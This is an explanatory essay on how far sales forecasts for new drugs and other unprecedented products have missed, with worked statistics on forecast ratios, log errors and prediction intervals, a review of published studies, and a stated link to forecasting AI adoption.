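# How wrong forecasts of unprecedented products have been, and what that implies for AI

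## What a launch forecast is and how its error is measured

A launch forecast is an estimate, made before a product goes on sale, of how much of it people will buy or use. Drug companies make such forecasts for new medicines, manufacturers make them for new devices, and investors make them for both. Products with no real predecessor are hard to forecast because forecasters usually extend a record of past sales, and these products have none. Artificial intelligence poses the same problem on a larger scale. Companies and governments are planning around estimates of how quickly people will adopt it, and those estimates rest on only a few years of data. Forecasters of drugs and new technologies have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have compared many of their forecasts with what happened.

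### What forecasters predict, and for whom

Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, distinguish adoption, the number of customers who have bought at least one unit, from sales, which also count repeat purchases and replacements. The two numbers are nearly equal for a washing machine in its first years. They differ for a daily pill, because a thousand patients who quit after a month count as the same number of adopters as a thousand who stay on it for years, but buy far fewer pills.

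A manufacturer uses a launch forecast to decide whether to launch a product and then how large a factory to build, which depends on when demand will peak and how high. It needs a figure for every year because standard investment appraisal discounts money that arrives later. A company that expects a slow start can also keep selling the product through poor early sales instead of abandoning it.

In the drug industry, the usual headline figure is peak sales, the highest annual sales a drug ever reaches. This figure makes projects easy to compare, but the forecast is hard to check because the peak may come a decade after launch and can't be confirmed until sales have fallen. Stock analysts publish their own sales forecasts, and investors use the average, called the consensus forecast, to value the company. The public bodies and insurers that pay for medicines want a budget impact estimate, which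 forecasts what a new drug will cost them. In some countries they ask the manufacturer for the underlying numbers.

Any check of a forecast against the outcome depends on the forecast's horizon and unit. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast of third-year sales made at launch has a longer horizon than one made two years later, so a fair comparison keeps them separate. The unit matters because sales can be measured in packs or in revenue. If a company correctly predicts the number of packs but then has to cut its price by a third, its revenue forecast will be 50% too high.

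### Degrees of newness

A first-in-class drug works by a mechanism that no approved drug has used before. A follow-on drug enters a class where another is already on sale. Lovastatin, which US regulators approved in 1987, was the first of the cholesterol-lowering statins. Atorvastatin (Lipitor), a follow-on, arrived about a decade later and far outsold it, so the first drug in a class doesn't always sell the most.

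A forecaster of an unprecedented product still has some information to start from. A drug with a novel mechanism may treat a common disease such as diabetes, where doctors already know how many patients there are and what insurers pay for existing treatments. But the forecaster lacks evidence of how doctors and patients will respond to this kind of drug. The gap is bigger for a new-to-the-world product, one that creates a category buyers have not seen before. Before the first microwave ovens reached kitchens, there was no count of microwave-oven customers and no settled view of what the ovens were for.

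### The forecast ratio

The simplest way to score a forecast is to divide it by the actual result, which gives the forecast ratio. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, 2 means the forecast was twice the result, and 0.5 means it was half the result. Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies*, use this ratio for new drugs in Austria and call it the "accuracy ratio". Many other researchers report percentage errors instead, or divide the result by the forecast.

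Percentage error is the forecast ratio minus one, so a ratio of 2 becomes +100% and a ratio of 0.5 becomes −50%. Both forecasts miss by a factor of two, but the first error looks twice as large. The gap widens with the size of the miss. A forecast ten times too high has an error of +900%, while one ten times too low has an error of −90%. Because a sensible forecast can't be below zero, an underestimate can't be worse than −100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) lists this among the disadvantages of the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the percentage errors with their signs removed.

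This can also change which forecaster scores best. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 million or 200 million. A forecaster who says 50 million will be exactly right half the time and 75% off the other half, for an average error of 37.5%. One who says 200 million will be exactly right half the time and 300% off the other half, for an average of 150%. One who says 100 million will be within a factor of two either way, but will average 75%. The lowest forecast scores best, although sales of 50 million are no more likely than sales of 200 million. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) shows that choosing between methods by mean absolute percentage error systematically favors those that predict too low. Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to outcome instead.

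The error is the natural logarithm, written ln, of the forecast divided by the actual result. The natural logarithm of a number is the power of e (about 2.718) that gives that number. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, because ln 1 is 0. A forecast of twice the actual result has an error of +0.69 and a forecast of half has an error of −0.69, so the two errors are equal in size with opposite signs. Forecasts ten times too high and ten times too low have errors of +2.30 and −2.30.

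The idea of measuring relative change with logarithms predates its use in forecasting research. In *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) compare two goods that cost 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second costs 25% more than the first, but the first costs only 20% less than the second. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio is the only measure of relative change that avoids this asymmetry, adds up correctly over successive changes, and agrees with ordinary percentages when the changes are small.

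### Bias and spread: five invented launches

A set of forecasts can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the typical direction of error, and the median forecast ratio measures it. Spread is how widely the errors scatter around the bias, and the standard deviation of the natural log of the forecast ratio measures it. Here are five invented launches, with sales in millions of dollars.

| Launch | Forecast | Actual | Percentage error | Forecast ratio | ln of ratio |
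|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | −50% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| B | 120 | 150 | −20% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| C | 60 | 50 | +20% | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| D | 200 | 100 | +100% | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| E | 90 | 30 | +200% | 3.0 | +1.10 |

The median ratio, the middle one of the five, is 1.2, so the typical forecast was 20% too high. The mean is 7.5 divided by 5, or 1.5. The logs average 0.21. Their standard deviation is 0.71, found by adding up the squared distances from that average, dividing by one less than the number of cases, and taking the square root. Raising e to the power 0.71 gives about 2, so a typical miss in this set is a factor of two above or below the centre.

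Doubling all five forecasts doubles the median ratio to 2.4 but leaves the spread at 0.71, because it adds the same 0.69 to the log of every ratio and so doesn't change the distances between them. This kind of bias is easy to fix in principle. Anyone who knows that a group's forecasts are typically 20% too high can divide them by 1.2, though this won't reduce the spread.

With the original forecasts, if launch E had sold 3 million instead of 30 million, its ratio would have been 30 instead of 3. The mean ratio would have risen from 1.5 to 6.9, which is not close to the ratio of any of the five launches, while the median would have stayed at 1.2. Extreme errors can also dominate averages in real data. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition that covered 1,001 data series. Five of those series dominated the rankings by root mean square error, a popular measure.

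Because the median is so steady, it can hide a large miss. It would also stay at 1.2 if launch E had sold almost nothing, which would matter a good deal to whoever built the factory for E. The spread does reflect the miss, rising from 0.71 to 1.61, which is one reason to report both numbers. Neither number measures error in dollars, so a ratio of 2 counts the same for a drug expected to sell $10 million as for one expected to sell $5 billion.

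The mean also depends on whether the ratio is forecast divided by actual or actual divided by forecast, which matters when comparing studies. The five original ratios, forecast divided by actual, have a mean of 1.5, which suggests forecasts 50% too high. Dividing actual by forecast instead gives 2, 1.25, 0.83, 0.5 and 0.33, and their mean of 0.98 suggests almost no bias. A published median can be converted from one form to the other by dividing 1 by it, as 1 divided by 1.2 gives 0.83 here, but a published mean cannot.

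### Why errors multiply

A drug forecast typically multiplies the number of people with the disease by the share whom doctors diagnose, the share who get this drug, the number of packs per patient, and the price per pack. If each of those five inputs is 20% too high, the forecast is about 2.5 times the correct figure, because 1.2 to the fifth power is 2.49. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, explain that many small random effects produce a normal distribution, or bell curve, when they add up, and a lognormal distribution when they multiply. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve and the quantity itself has a long tail to the right.

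Fitting a bell curve directly to the ratios produces impossible values. The five ratios in the table have a mean of 1.5 and an ordinary standard deviation of about 1.0, so a 95% range would run from −0.5 to 3.5, and a negative ratio would require negative sales. Limpert and Stahel found the same problem in published measurements of insulin in rats, where the conventional summary implied that 4% of the animals had negative insulin levels.

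In a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of e to the power of half the squared spread. If forecasters are as likely to be too high as too low, the median ratio is 1, and with a spread of 1 the mean ratio is about 1.65. A reader who saw only the mean would conclude that the forecasters were far too optimistic.

The data are seldom enough to tell whether the lognormal assumption holds. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, drew thousands of simulated samples of ten values from a strongly skewed lognormal distribution and tested whether each fit a bell curve. Between a third and a half of the samples passed, depending on the test. They advise deciding from the nature of the quantity, which must always be positive and have meaningful ratios between its values. Forecast ratios meet both conditions, except when a product sells nothing and the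 ratio has no finite value. The lognormal is also only an approximation in the tails, so ranges built on it will be too narrow if real launches include more disasters than it allows for.

### From past errors to a prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Forecasters of new products seldom give one, and Goodwin and colleagues found almost only single-number forecasts in the literature. A forecaster can build an interval from just a record of past forecast ratios.

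In a bell curve, the middle 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. (For 95% the multiplier is 1.96, and a table in the textbook section *Prediction intervals* gives others.) The log of the forecast ratio follows a bell curve, so the interval for the log is the centre plus or minus 1.28 times the spread. Undoing the logarithm turns plus and minus into multiply and divide:

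- centre = new forecast ÷ median forecast ratio
- low end = centre ÷ e^(1.28 × spread)
- high end = centre × e^(1.28 × spread)

If a sixth invented product has a forecast of 100 million, applying the record of the original five means dividing by 1.2, which puts the centre at 83 million. The spread of 0.71 gives a factor of 2.49, so the 80% interval runs from 33.5 million to 207 million. If launch E were the extreme miss, the factor would be 7.8 and the interval would run from about 11 million to 650 million. Spreads of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correspond to factors of 1.9, 3.6 and 6.8.

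The interval of 33.5 to 207 million is still too narrow, because five cases give only a rough estimate of the true centre and spread. The standard correction for such a small sample raises the multiplier from 1.28 to about 1.68, which widens the interval to roughly 25 to 275 million.

### Choosing the reference class

The five launches are a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes are the basis for judging a new case. The result depends on which cases are included. A forecaster with a new cancer drug could use all drugs, all cancer drugs, or only first-in-class cancer drugs. The narrower sets resemble the new drug more closely but contain fewer cases, so their medians and spreads are less reliable. Companies also drop some products before launch and withdraw others soon after. A researcher who needs several years of sales has to leave those out, which probably makes past forecasts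 look better than they were.

Suppose launch E was a subscription service and the other four were devices that customers bought outright. If the sixth product is also a device, one could reasonably drop E. The median ratio of the remaining four is 1.0, so no correction for bias is needed, and the spread falls to 0.59. Using the plain 1.28 multiplier again, the interval for the same 100 million forecast becomes 47 to 213 million. The low end is 40% higher only because of a judgment about which past launches count as similar.

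## How far forecasts for new drugs missed

Researchers have checked the sales estimates that stock analysts publish for investors and the estimates that drug companies submit to the public bodies that pay for medicines. Both missed by large factors. The researchers disagree about whether forecasts run too high or too low, with median forecast ratios ranging from about 0.75 to about 2.1. They agree much more closely on the scatter. In most of their data, a typical miss is a factor of about three above or below the centre, compared with a factor of two for the five invented launches.

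### Analysts' forecasts of peak sales

The best-known check is *Pharmaceutical Forecasting* (2013), by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf of the consulting firm McKinsey. It compared about 1,700 consensus forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 with each drug's actual peak sales. The forecasts were made at different times, from a year before launch to several years after it. According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, more than 60% of them missed by more than 40% (a forecast ratio above 1.4 or below 0.6), and a sizable number overshot by more than 160% (a ratio above 2.6).

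The median forecast, however, came within 4% of the actual peak. The analysts as a group had almost no bias, but that was little help to anyone relying on their forecast for a single drug.

Forecasts improved slowly as analysts got more information. They were off by 71% of actual peak sales a year before launch, 58% at launch, and still 45% six years after launch, when analysts had a long sales record to extend. *Prediction is hard* (2013), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, gives about 40% for five years after launch. Peak sales are an awkward measure for the newer drugs in the set, though. A drug launched in 2011 had been on the market for less than three years when the paper appeared in October 2013, so its sales had probably not yet peaked.

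### First-year sales against the consensus

McKinsey consultants compared the first-year sales of 210 drugs launched between 2003 and 2009 with consensus forecasts from one year before launch. *The secret of successful drug launches* (Ahlawat, Chierchia and van Arkel, 2014) summarises the results, which come from a longer McKinsey compendium, *Beyond the storm*. Two-thirds of the drugs sold less than 80% of the forecast, and 44% of all the drugs sold 40% of it or less, which means a forecast ratio of at least 2.5.

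Industry writers still repeat the two-thirds figure. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) cited it in July, about 17 years after the newest drug in McKinsey's sample went on sale. Consultants who studied later launches got quite different results. Deloitte's *Key factors to improve drug launches* compares the sales of 149 drugs that US regulators approved between 2012 and 2017 with the consensus forecast for each at the time of approval.

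| First-year sales as a share of forecast | Forecast ratio | McKinsey, 210 launches, 2003–09 | Deloitte, 149 launches, 2012–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80% | Above 1.25 | 66% | 36% |
| 80% to 120% | 0.83 to 1.25 | 8% | 16% |
| 120% to 200% | 0.5 to 0.83 | 13% | 22% |
| Over 200% | Below 0.5 | 13% | 26% |

In McKinsey's sample, the typical forecast was about double the drug's actual sales. In Deloitte's sample, nearly half the drugs beat their forecasts by more than 20%, and a quarter sold more than twice as much as forecast.

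Some of this gap comes from the way the two firms built their samples. Deloitte left out every drug that sold less than $50 million over its first three years. That rule removes the worst flops, which have the highest forecast ratios, but keeps all the surprise successes. Deloitte's forecasts were also up to a year fresher. And when a drug launched in the last quarter of a calendar year, Deloitte counted the following year as its first, so that a few weeks of sales weren't treated as a full year. It's hard to say how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for these differences. Analysts may have become more cautious between the two periods, but the two samples aren't enough to tell.

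L.E.K. Consulting's *Biopharma Launch Trends* falls between the two. L.E.K., another consultancy, tracks more than 450 US launches since 2004. For drugs launched through 2016, it compared total sales over the first three years with the consensus forecast at launch, or as close to launch as possible. About 40% of the drugs fell more than 20% short of the forecast. (The list of key findings gives "about half", but the main text and the chart both give 40%.) In infectious disease, immunology and cardiovascular disease, the share was about 50%.

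The newest figures come from the consultancy ZS, in Jain and Sinha's *What 69 U.S. products reveal about first-launch performance over time*, which covers companies that launched their first product between 2018 and 2024. In the launch year, 27 of the 69 products sold less than 80% of the forecast, 12 came within 20% of it, and 30 beat it by more than 20%. Measured against analysts' original forecasts, the share that fell short rose from 40% in the launch year to 65% two years later. Analysts had cut their second-year forecasts by about 40% for 40 of the products and roughly doubled them for another 22.

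Most drugs that missed their first-year forecasts didn't catch up, so a late start doesn't seem to explain most of the misses. A six-month delay can halve first-year sales without changing a drug's eventual market, but of the launches that lagged in year one, 78% still lagged in year two in McKinsey's data, 70% in Deloitte's, and 24 out of 27 in ZS's. Deloitte describes one drug that did recover, a large company's heart drug that at first took in only a tenth of its forecast revenue because Medicare plans were slow to cover it and doctors were reluctant to switch patients. By the third year its sales had grown tenfold.

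All four consultancies sell advice on launching drugs, so they have some interest in showing that launches go wrong. The public bodies that pay for medicines don't sell such advice, and they have records of exactly what they bought.

### What companies told the payers

The most useful of these checks comes from Austria, where a company that wants the social insurers to pay for a medicine must forecast how many packs it will sell in each of the first three years. Kossmeier and colleagues, several of whom work for the federation of those insurers, compared the forecasts with the number of packs the insurers paid for. They included 102 drugs from applications made from 2005 to 2014. All were at least new substances, not copies of old ones, and had three full years of sales. Because the insurance covers more than 98% of the population, the payment records capture nearly all sales outside hospitals.

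The median ratio of forecast to actual figures over the three years was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74), and individual ratios ran from 0.15 to 37.5. Companies forecast too high a figure for 60.8% of the drugs. Forecasts missed by more than a factor of two for 55.9% of the drugs. The forecast was more than twice the actual figure for 37.3% and less than half of it for 18.6%.

The median rose from 1.18 in the first year to 1.30 in the second and 1.34 in the third. Companies didn't get better at forecasting over the decade. The researchers found no significant link between a forecast's accuracy and the year of the application, though they did find a difference between more and less innovative drugs. They counted packs rather than revenue, so none of the error comes from wrong price forecasts.

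The bias was larger in Wales. *Estimated Versus Observed Expenditure Associated with Medicines* (Keeping, Deslandes and colleagues, 2019) compared companies' spending forecasts with the health service's actual spending on 49 medicines that the country's appraisal body recommended between 2005 and 2013. It measured actual spending at list prices or, in hospitals, at the prices the health service paid. Companies overestimated spending on 38 of the 49 medicines (78%) over three years combined, and on 42 in at least one year. The paper's abstract gives the second share as 82%, a figure that Kossmeier and colleagues repeat, but 42 out of 49 is 86%.

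Total predicted spending was 41% too high in the first year, 52% in the second and 62% in the third. In the first year, companies predicted more than twice the actual spending for 23 of the 49 medicines, so the median ratio of predicted to actual spending was probably a little under 2. Eleven medicines had no sales that year, and four had none in any of the three years. The ratio is infinite for medicines with no sales, so it has no usable mean, but the median can still be calculated.

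### Fitting a lognormal to the Austrian shares

Austrian law keeps the individual forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the spread directly. They can estimate it from the published shares if they assume that the logs of the ratios follow a bell curve.

1. **The centre.** The median ratio is 1.33, and ln 1.33 is 0.285. The two cut-offs in the published shares, 2 and 0.5, have logs of +0.693 and −0.693.
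2. **The upper tail.** In any bell curve, 37.3% of cases lie more than 0.324 standard deviations above the centre. Here 37.3% of cases lie above the cut-off of +0.693, which is 0.408 above the centre. So 0.324 standard deviations equal 0.408, and one standard deviation is 0.408 ÷ 0.324, or 1.26.
3. **The lower tail.** In any bell curve, 18.6% of cases lie more than 0.893 standard deviations below the centre. The cut-off of −0.693 is 0.978 below the centre here, which gives 0.978 ÷ 0.893, or 1.10.

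The two answers differ slightly because the lognormal doesn't fit perfectly, and 1.2 is a fair value between them. A spread of 1.2 means forecasts typically missed by a factor of 3.3.

The fitted lognormal, with a median of 1.33 and a spread of 1.2, implies that companies overestimated 59% of the drugs. The actual share was 60.8%, a published figure that was not used in the fit.

The same curve fits the extremes less well. It would put three or four of the 102 drugs below a ratio of 0.15, but none was that low. It would also produce a ratio of 37.5 or more in only about one sample in four. The largest overestimates seem to be bigger than the curve predicts, and the largest underestimates smaller. A drug can sell almost nothing, but the number of patients limits how far its sales can exceed the forecast.

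If a company forecasts sales of 100,000 packs of a new drug over three years, the formula with these numbers gives an 80% range of about 16,000 to 350,000 packs, centred on 75,000. The forecast is still informative, but a payer who budgeted for 100,000 packs, plus or minus 20%, would usually have the wrong budget.

### Two small checks: Ireland and Bulgaria

Two other national studies are far too small to show much about bias, but they publish figures for individual drugs or for the spread of forecast errors.

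*A retrospective analysis of budget impact models* (Lamrock, McCullagh and colleagues, 2020) is an Irish study in which only 12 of 113 company submissions were usable. It excluded drugs with several uses, hospital drugs, and drugs that Ireland had not funded for a full year. Companies overestimated use for six drugs and underestimated it for the other six. The worst overestimate was for a drug used 94% less than predicted, a forecast ratio of about 17. The worst underestimate was for a drug used 1,017% more than predicted, a ratio of about 0.09. Based on first-year figures for all 12 drugs, the median ratio is about 0.75 and the spread is 1.16, almost the same as in Austria.

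Lamrock and colleagues also tested a common way of putting a range around a forecast. They rebuilt each company's model and ran it 1,000 times, letting every input except the price vary by up to 20% either way. Actual use stayed inside the resulting range in every year for only three of the 12 drugs, and one of those three had only one year of data. Small errors in the inputs multiply in a drug forecast, but the companies' inputs were evidently wrong by much more than 20%.

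*Accuracy of Budget Impact Projections in Bulgarian Health Technology Assessment* (Kostadinov, Raycheva and colleagues, 2025) follows the 12 medicines that Bulgaria's reimbursement authority approved in 2019. Ten can be compared, because one had no published patient projection and another is paid for through a separate HIV programme. The median forecast ratio for patient numbers was about 0.9 in the first year. By the fifth year it had fallen to about 0.6, meaning the typical drug had 1.6 times as many patients as the company projected.

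Forecasts for two cancer drugs missed in opposite directions. The company behind avelumab projected eight patients for year five, but the insurance fund paid for roughly 170 a month. For cobimetinib, the projection was 45 patients and the actual number was about one. Errors like these cancelled out in the cost forecasts, so the average bias was close to zero, but actual costs typically differed from projected costs by a factor of more than four (a scatter of 1.48 on the log scale). With only ten drugs, two such cases are enough to produce most of that scatter, so it is weak evidence that Bulgarian forecasts are worse than Austrian ones.

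### Why the bias differs from study to study

The method used to estimate the Austrian spread also works on other published shares. In McKinsey's sample, 44% of ratios were above 2.5 and 13% were below 0.5, which implies a median of about 2.1 and a spread of about 1.25. Deloitte's shares imply a median of about 0.9 and a spread of about 0.9. For the forecasts Cha and colleagues collected, a median of 1 and more than 60% of ratios outside 0.6 to 1.4 imply a spread of at least 0.8.

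| Source | Drugs | What forecasters predicted | Median ratio | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | 260 | Analysts: peak sales, at many dates | About 1 | 0.8 or more |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 210 | Analysts: first-year sales, a year before launch | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| Deloitte | 149 | Analysts: first-year sales, at approval | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kossmeier and colleagues | 102 | Companies: packs over three years | 1.33 | 1.2 |
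| Keeping and colleagues | 49 | Companies: first-year spending | Just under 2 | 1 or more |
| Lamrock and colleagues | 12 | Companies: first-year use | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Kostadinov and colleagues | 10 | Companies: cost | About 1 | 1.48 |

The medians depend heavily on which drugs the researchers included. Deloitte dropped poor sellers, which pushes the median down, while Keeping and colleagues included drugs with no sales, which pushes it up. Choosing drugs by the size of the forecast has a similar effect. EvaluatePharma's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013), a summary of a five-year review of major launches, reports that the drugs with the highest expectations often disappointed, while some with low expectations far exceeded them. Studying only the most eagerly awaited drugs will therefore make forecasts look too high, and studying only the successes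 will make them look too low, even if forecasts for the full set are unbiased.

Researchers also differ in how they treat new uses, which companies often add after a drug is approved for one disease. Lamrock and colleagues excluded drugs with several uses, and Keeping and colleagues took care to count only spending on the use in the forecast. The Bulgarian counts include patients taking the drug for any use, and Kostadinov and colleagues think that added uses explain much of the growth beyond the projections. If so, the Bulgarian companies may have been roughly right about the disease they were asked about. Cha and colleagues suggested that added uses may also explain why analysts tended to underestimate the peak sales of cancer drugs. Companies in Austria also underestimated the typical drug in the group that includes cancer medicines, with a median ratio of 0.71.

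Other patterns are not consistent across studies. Cha and colleagues found that analysts tended to overestimate cardiovascular drugs, while the Austrian median for them was 0.74. L.E.K. found that small companies were more likely than large ones to fall short of forecasts, and Fierce Pharma reports the same tendency in the McKinsey peak-sales data. Deloitte found the opposite. Its $50 million floor probably matters here too, because it tends to remove small companies' failed launches, and only 22 of Deloitte's 149 launches came from small companies.

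ZS, Kossmeier and colleagues, and Keeping and colleagues all found that forecasts for later years were too high more often or by a larger margin, so a researcher who stops after one year will report less overestimation than one who waits for three.

Some of the most striking figures are means, which one extreme estimate can inflate. Broder and colleagues (2018) compared 25 published estimates of what new drugs would cost the US health system with actual sales, and found an average ratio of 5.5. Kossmeier and colleagues cite this as much larger than the Austrian overestimate, but the Austrian figure is a median. One of the American estimates, for a group of cholesterol drugs called PCSK9 inhibitors, was 37.5 times actual sales (by coincidence also the Austrian maximum), and it accounts for more than a quarter of the sum of the ratios. Amgen, which sells a PCSK9 inhibitor, paid for the Broder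 study.

### Why the spread is large almost everywhere

Most of the choices that move the median affect the spread much less, because a bias shared by every forecast leaves the spread unchanged. But leaving out drugs that flopped does narrow it, which is the most likely reason Deloitte's spread is one of the smallest in the table.

The peak-sales forecasts also look less scattered than the rest. They may really be less scattered, because averaging several analysts' forecasts should remove some individual mistakes. But the spread of 0.8 combines forecasts made before launch with others made years after it. The 71% error a year before launch is a better guide to a new product. It implies a spread of about 0.7 if 71% is the mean size of the errors, and about 1.3 if it is the median.

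Prices can't explain most of the scatter. The Austrian researchers counted packs, the Irish ones valued predicted and actual use at the same list price, and the Bulgarian ones applied the observed cost per patient to the projected number of patients. In all three cases the companies were wrong about how many people would take the drug, or for how long. The Dutch health care institute, a public body with nothing to sell, was also wrong. It forecast that new hepatitis C drugs would cost between €388 million and €510 million, but they cost €248 million, a forecast ratio of 1.6 to 2.1.

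One clear exception is a 2012 analysis of medicines in the English health service, cited by Keeping and colleagues, in which 70% of estimates came within 40% of actual costs. If the estimates were unbiased, their spread was only about 0.4, a third of the Austrian figure. The analysis excluded medicines for small groups of patients and those whose dose varies between patients. The Welsh data are similar on cost, though not on patient numbers. For medicines costing under £1,000 per patient a year, predicted and actual spending had a rank correlation of 0.88 in the first year (1 means identical ordering). For those costing over £3,000 it was 0.33, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero with 17 medicines in the group.

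## Whether first-in-class drugs are harder to forecast than later ones

Most studies of drug forecasts group all new drugs together, from the first treatment for a disease to the fifth drug in a crowded class. The few researchers who have separated out novel drugs disagree about whether novelty makes forecasts too high or too low. Only one study allows a usable estimate of how much forecast errors vary in each group, and it suggests that novelty barely changes the variation.

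The first-in-class label is too broad to identify the few drugs that are truly unprecedented. According to *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has counted 40% to 50% of the drugs it approved since 2019 as first-in-class, and just over half in 2021 and 2022.

### The Austrian drugs, split by novelty

Austria's social insurers grade each new medicine from 1 (a generic copy) to 8 (the first treatment for a disease). Kossmeier and colleagues used these grades to divide their 102 drugs into 62 follow-on drugs (grade 5, a new substance in an established class) and 40 "more innovative" ones (grades 6 to 8). The second group includes drugs that are not strictly first-in-class.

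| Group | Drugs | Median ratio (95% confidence interval) | Missed by more than a factor of two | Fitted spread | 80% range for a forecast of 100,000 packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More innovative | 40 | 1.84 (1.26 to 2.51) | 60% | 1.15 | 12,000 to 240,000 |
| Follow-on | 62 | 1.04 (0.74 to 1.35) | 53.2% | 1.11 | 23,000 to 400,000 |

The typical forecast for a follow-on drug was almost right, while the typical forecast for an innovative drug was 84% too high. Kossmeier and colleagues write in their abstract that forecasts for more innovative drugs "tended to be slightly more accurate", but their results contradict this, and in the discussion they describe the follow-on forecasts as the better ones.

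The last two columns come from fitting a lognormal to each group, as for the pooled data. For the innovative drugs, a spread of 1.15 puts 47% of the curve above a ratio of 2 and 13% below 0.5, which add up to the published 60%. For the follow-on drugs, a spread of 1.11 puts 28% above 2 and 25% below 0.5.

Because the spreads are so close, nearly all of the difference between the groups is bias. If the innovative drugs had shared the follow-on median of 1.04, a spread of 1.15 would have put about 55% of them off by more than a factor of two, close to the 53.2% for follow-on drugs. Even after correcting for that bias, the high end of a payer's forecast range would be 19 times the low end.

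These estimates rest on 24 severe misses among 40 drugs and 33 among 62. If three more of the innovative drugs had missed by a factor of two, their fitted spread would be about 1.5, and with three fewer it would be about 0.85. The data are therefore consistent with novelty either widening the scatter a good deal or narrowing it. The difference in bias is better supported (p = 0.025), but Kossmeier and colleagues tested half a dozen characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, so that p-value is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

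The type of market may also explain the bias. The median ratio was 2.15 for 30 drugs in what Kossmeier and colleagues call saturated markets, where companies have few new drugs in development, and 0.98 for 72 drugs in dynamic markets, such as cancer and infectious disease. That gap is larger than the one between innovative and follow-on drugs. Kossmeier and colleagues examined each characteristic separately, so we can't tell whether the innovative drugs were concentrated in saturated markets. Forecast accuracy had no visible connection with how much a drug improved on existing treatment (a rank correlation of 0.06), although only nine drugs offered a major benefit.

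### Analysts' forecasts for American launches

Cha and colleagues checked consensus forecasts of peak sales for 260 drugs. Fierce Pharma and StatsChat report that the forecasts for follow-on drugs were no more accurate than those for first-in-class drugs. This is surprising, because a forecaster of a follow-on drug can look at what its predecessor sold. The result agrees with the nearly equal Austrian spreads. But accuracy here means the size of the errors, so analysts may still have been too high on one group and too low on the other.

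The consultancy ZS did look at direction, and its results were the opposite of the Austrian ones. *What data can tell us about drug type and launch performance* (Sandadi, Bergen and Sharma, 2022) compared launch-year sales with the consensus forecast for new drugs that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2021. It counted a launch as a miss if it sold less than 90% of the forecast, which is a forecast ratio above 1.11.

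| Type of drug | Share of launches | Median forecast ratio | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment for a disease | 16% | 0.68 | 26% |
| For a specific group of patients within a disease | 20% | 0.83 | 31% |
| New mechanism, disease already treatable | 27% | 0.99 | 44% |
| Next in an existing class | 38% | 1.22 | Nearly 60% |

Analysts underestimated the most novel drugs and overestimated the least novel, with the bias shifting steadily as novelty fell. Forecasts for new-mechanism drugs, the closest match to first-in-class, had almost no bias. Novelty was also correlated with disease type. First-in-disease drugs made up more than 40% of launches for rare diseases, and rare-disease drugs overall met or beat their forecasts 67% of the time. For chronic illnesses such as diabetes, 58% of launches fell short of their forecasts, including some that were the first new drug in years. Sandadi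 and colleagues report that more novel drugs did better against forecasts within rare disease and within cancer, so disease type probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

These figures can't show whether the spread of forecast errors differs between new-mechanism and next-in-class drugs. The lognormal method gives a spread of about 0.75 for new-mechanism drugs and 0.4 for next-in-class ones, but these estimates are unstable because the 1.11 cut-off is very close to both medians. If the miss rate for new-mechanism drugs were three percentage points higher or lower, their estimated spread could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

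Among the 149 launches Deloitte studied, first-in-class drugs were also somewhat more likely to meet or beat their forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for drugs given priority review by the FDA (74% met or beat forecasts, against 47% of the others), specialty drugs (72% against 48%) and drugs designated for rare diseases (73% against 57%). Those drugs often treat serious conditions with few alternatives, and insurers have less room to refuse them.

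The Austrian and American samples differ in ways that could reverse the direction of the bias. The Austrian forecasts were companies' own estimates of packs sold over three years, while the American ones were analysts' estimates of launch-year revenue. The Austrian data also exclude hospital medicines, which probably removes many cancer and rare-disease drugs. Two samples are too few to show which difference matters most.

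### Estimates of what new drugs would cost

Broder and colleagues, whose average ratio of 5.5 comes from 25 published estimates of US spending, provide the most direct evidence that novelty makes forecasts too high. In their regression, first-in-class drugs had significantly greater overestimates, as did drugs with more eligible patients and those estimated more recently. Drug Discovery and Development's *Analysis Finds Actual Cost of New Drugs Is Far Less than Predicted* (2017), a press release from Broder's consulting firm, adds that ten estimates missed by more than $1 billion, eight of them too high and two too low.

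The sample is too small for much confidence in that regression. The 25 estimates cover only 14 drugs and one drug class, so several share an outcome and are not independent. They are also not a random sample, because Broder and colleagues could only use estimates that someone chose to publish. The press release links greater inaccuracy to drugs for smaller populations, whereas the published regression links overestimation to larger ones. Both could be true if the estimates for small populations missed in both directions. Amgen, which sponsored the study, also had an interest in showing that insurers' fears about cost were exaggerated.

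### The $7.2 billion estimate for PCSK9 drugs

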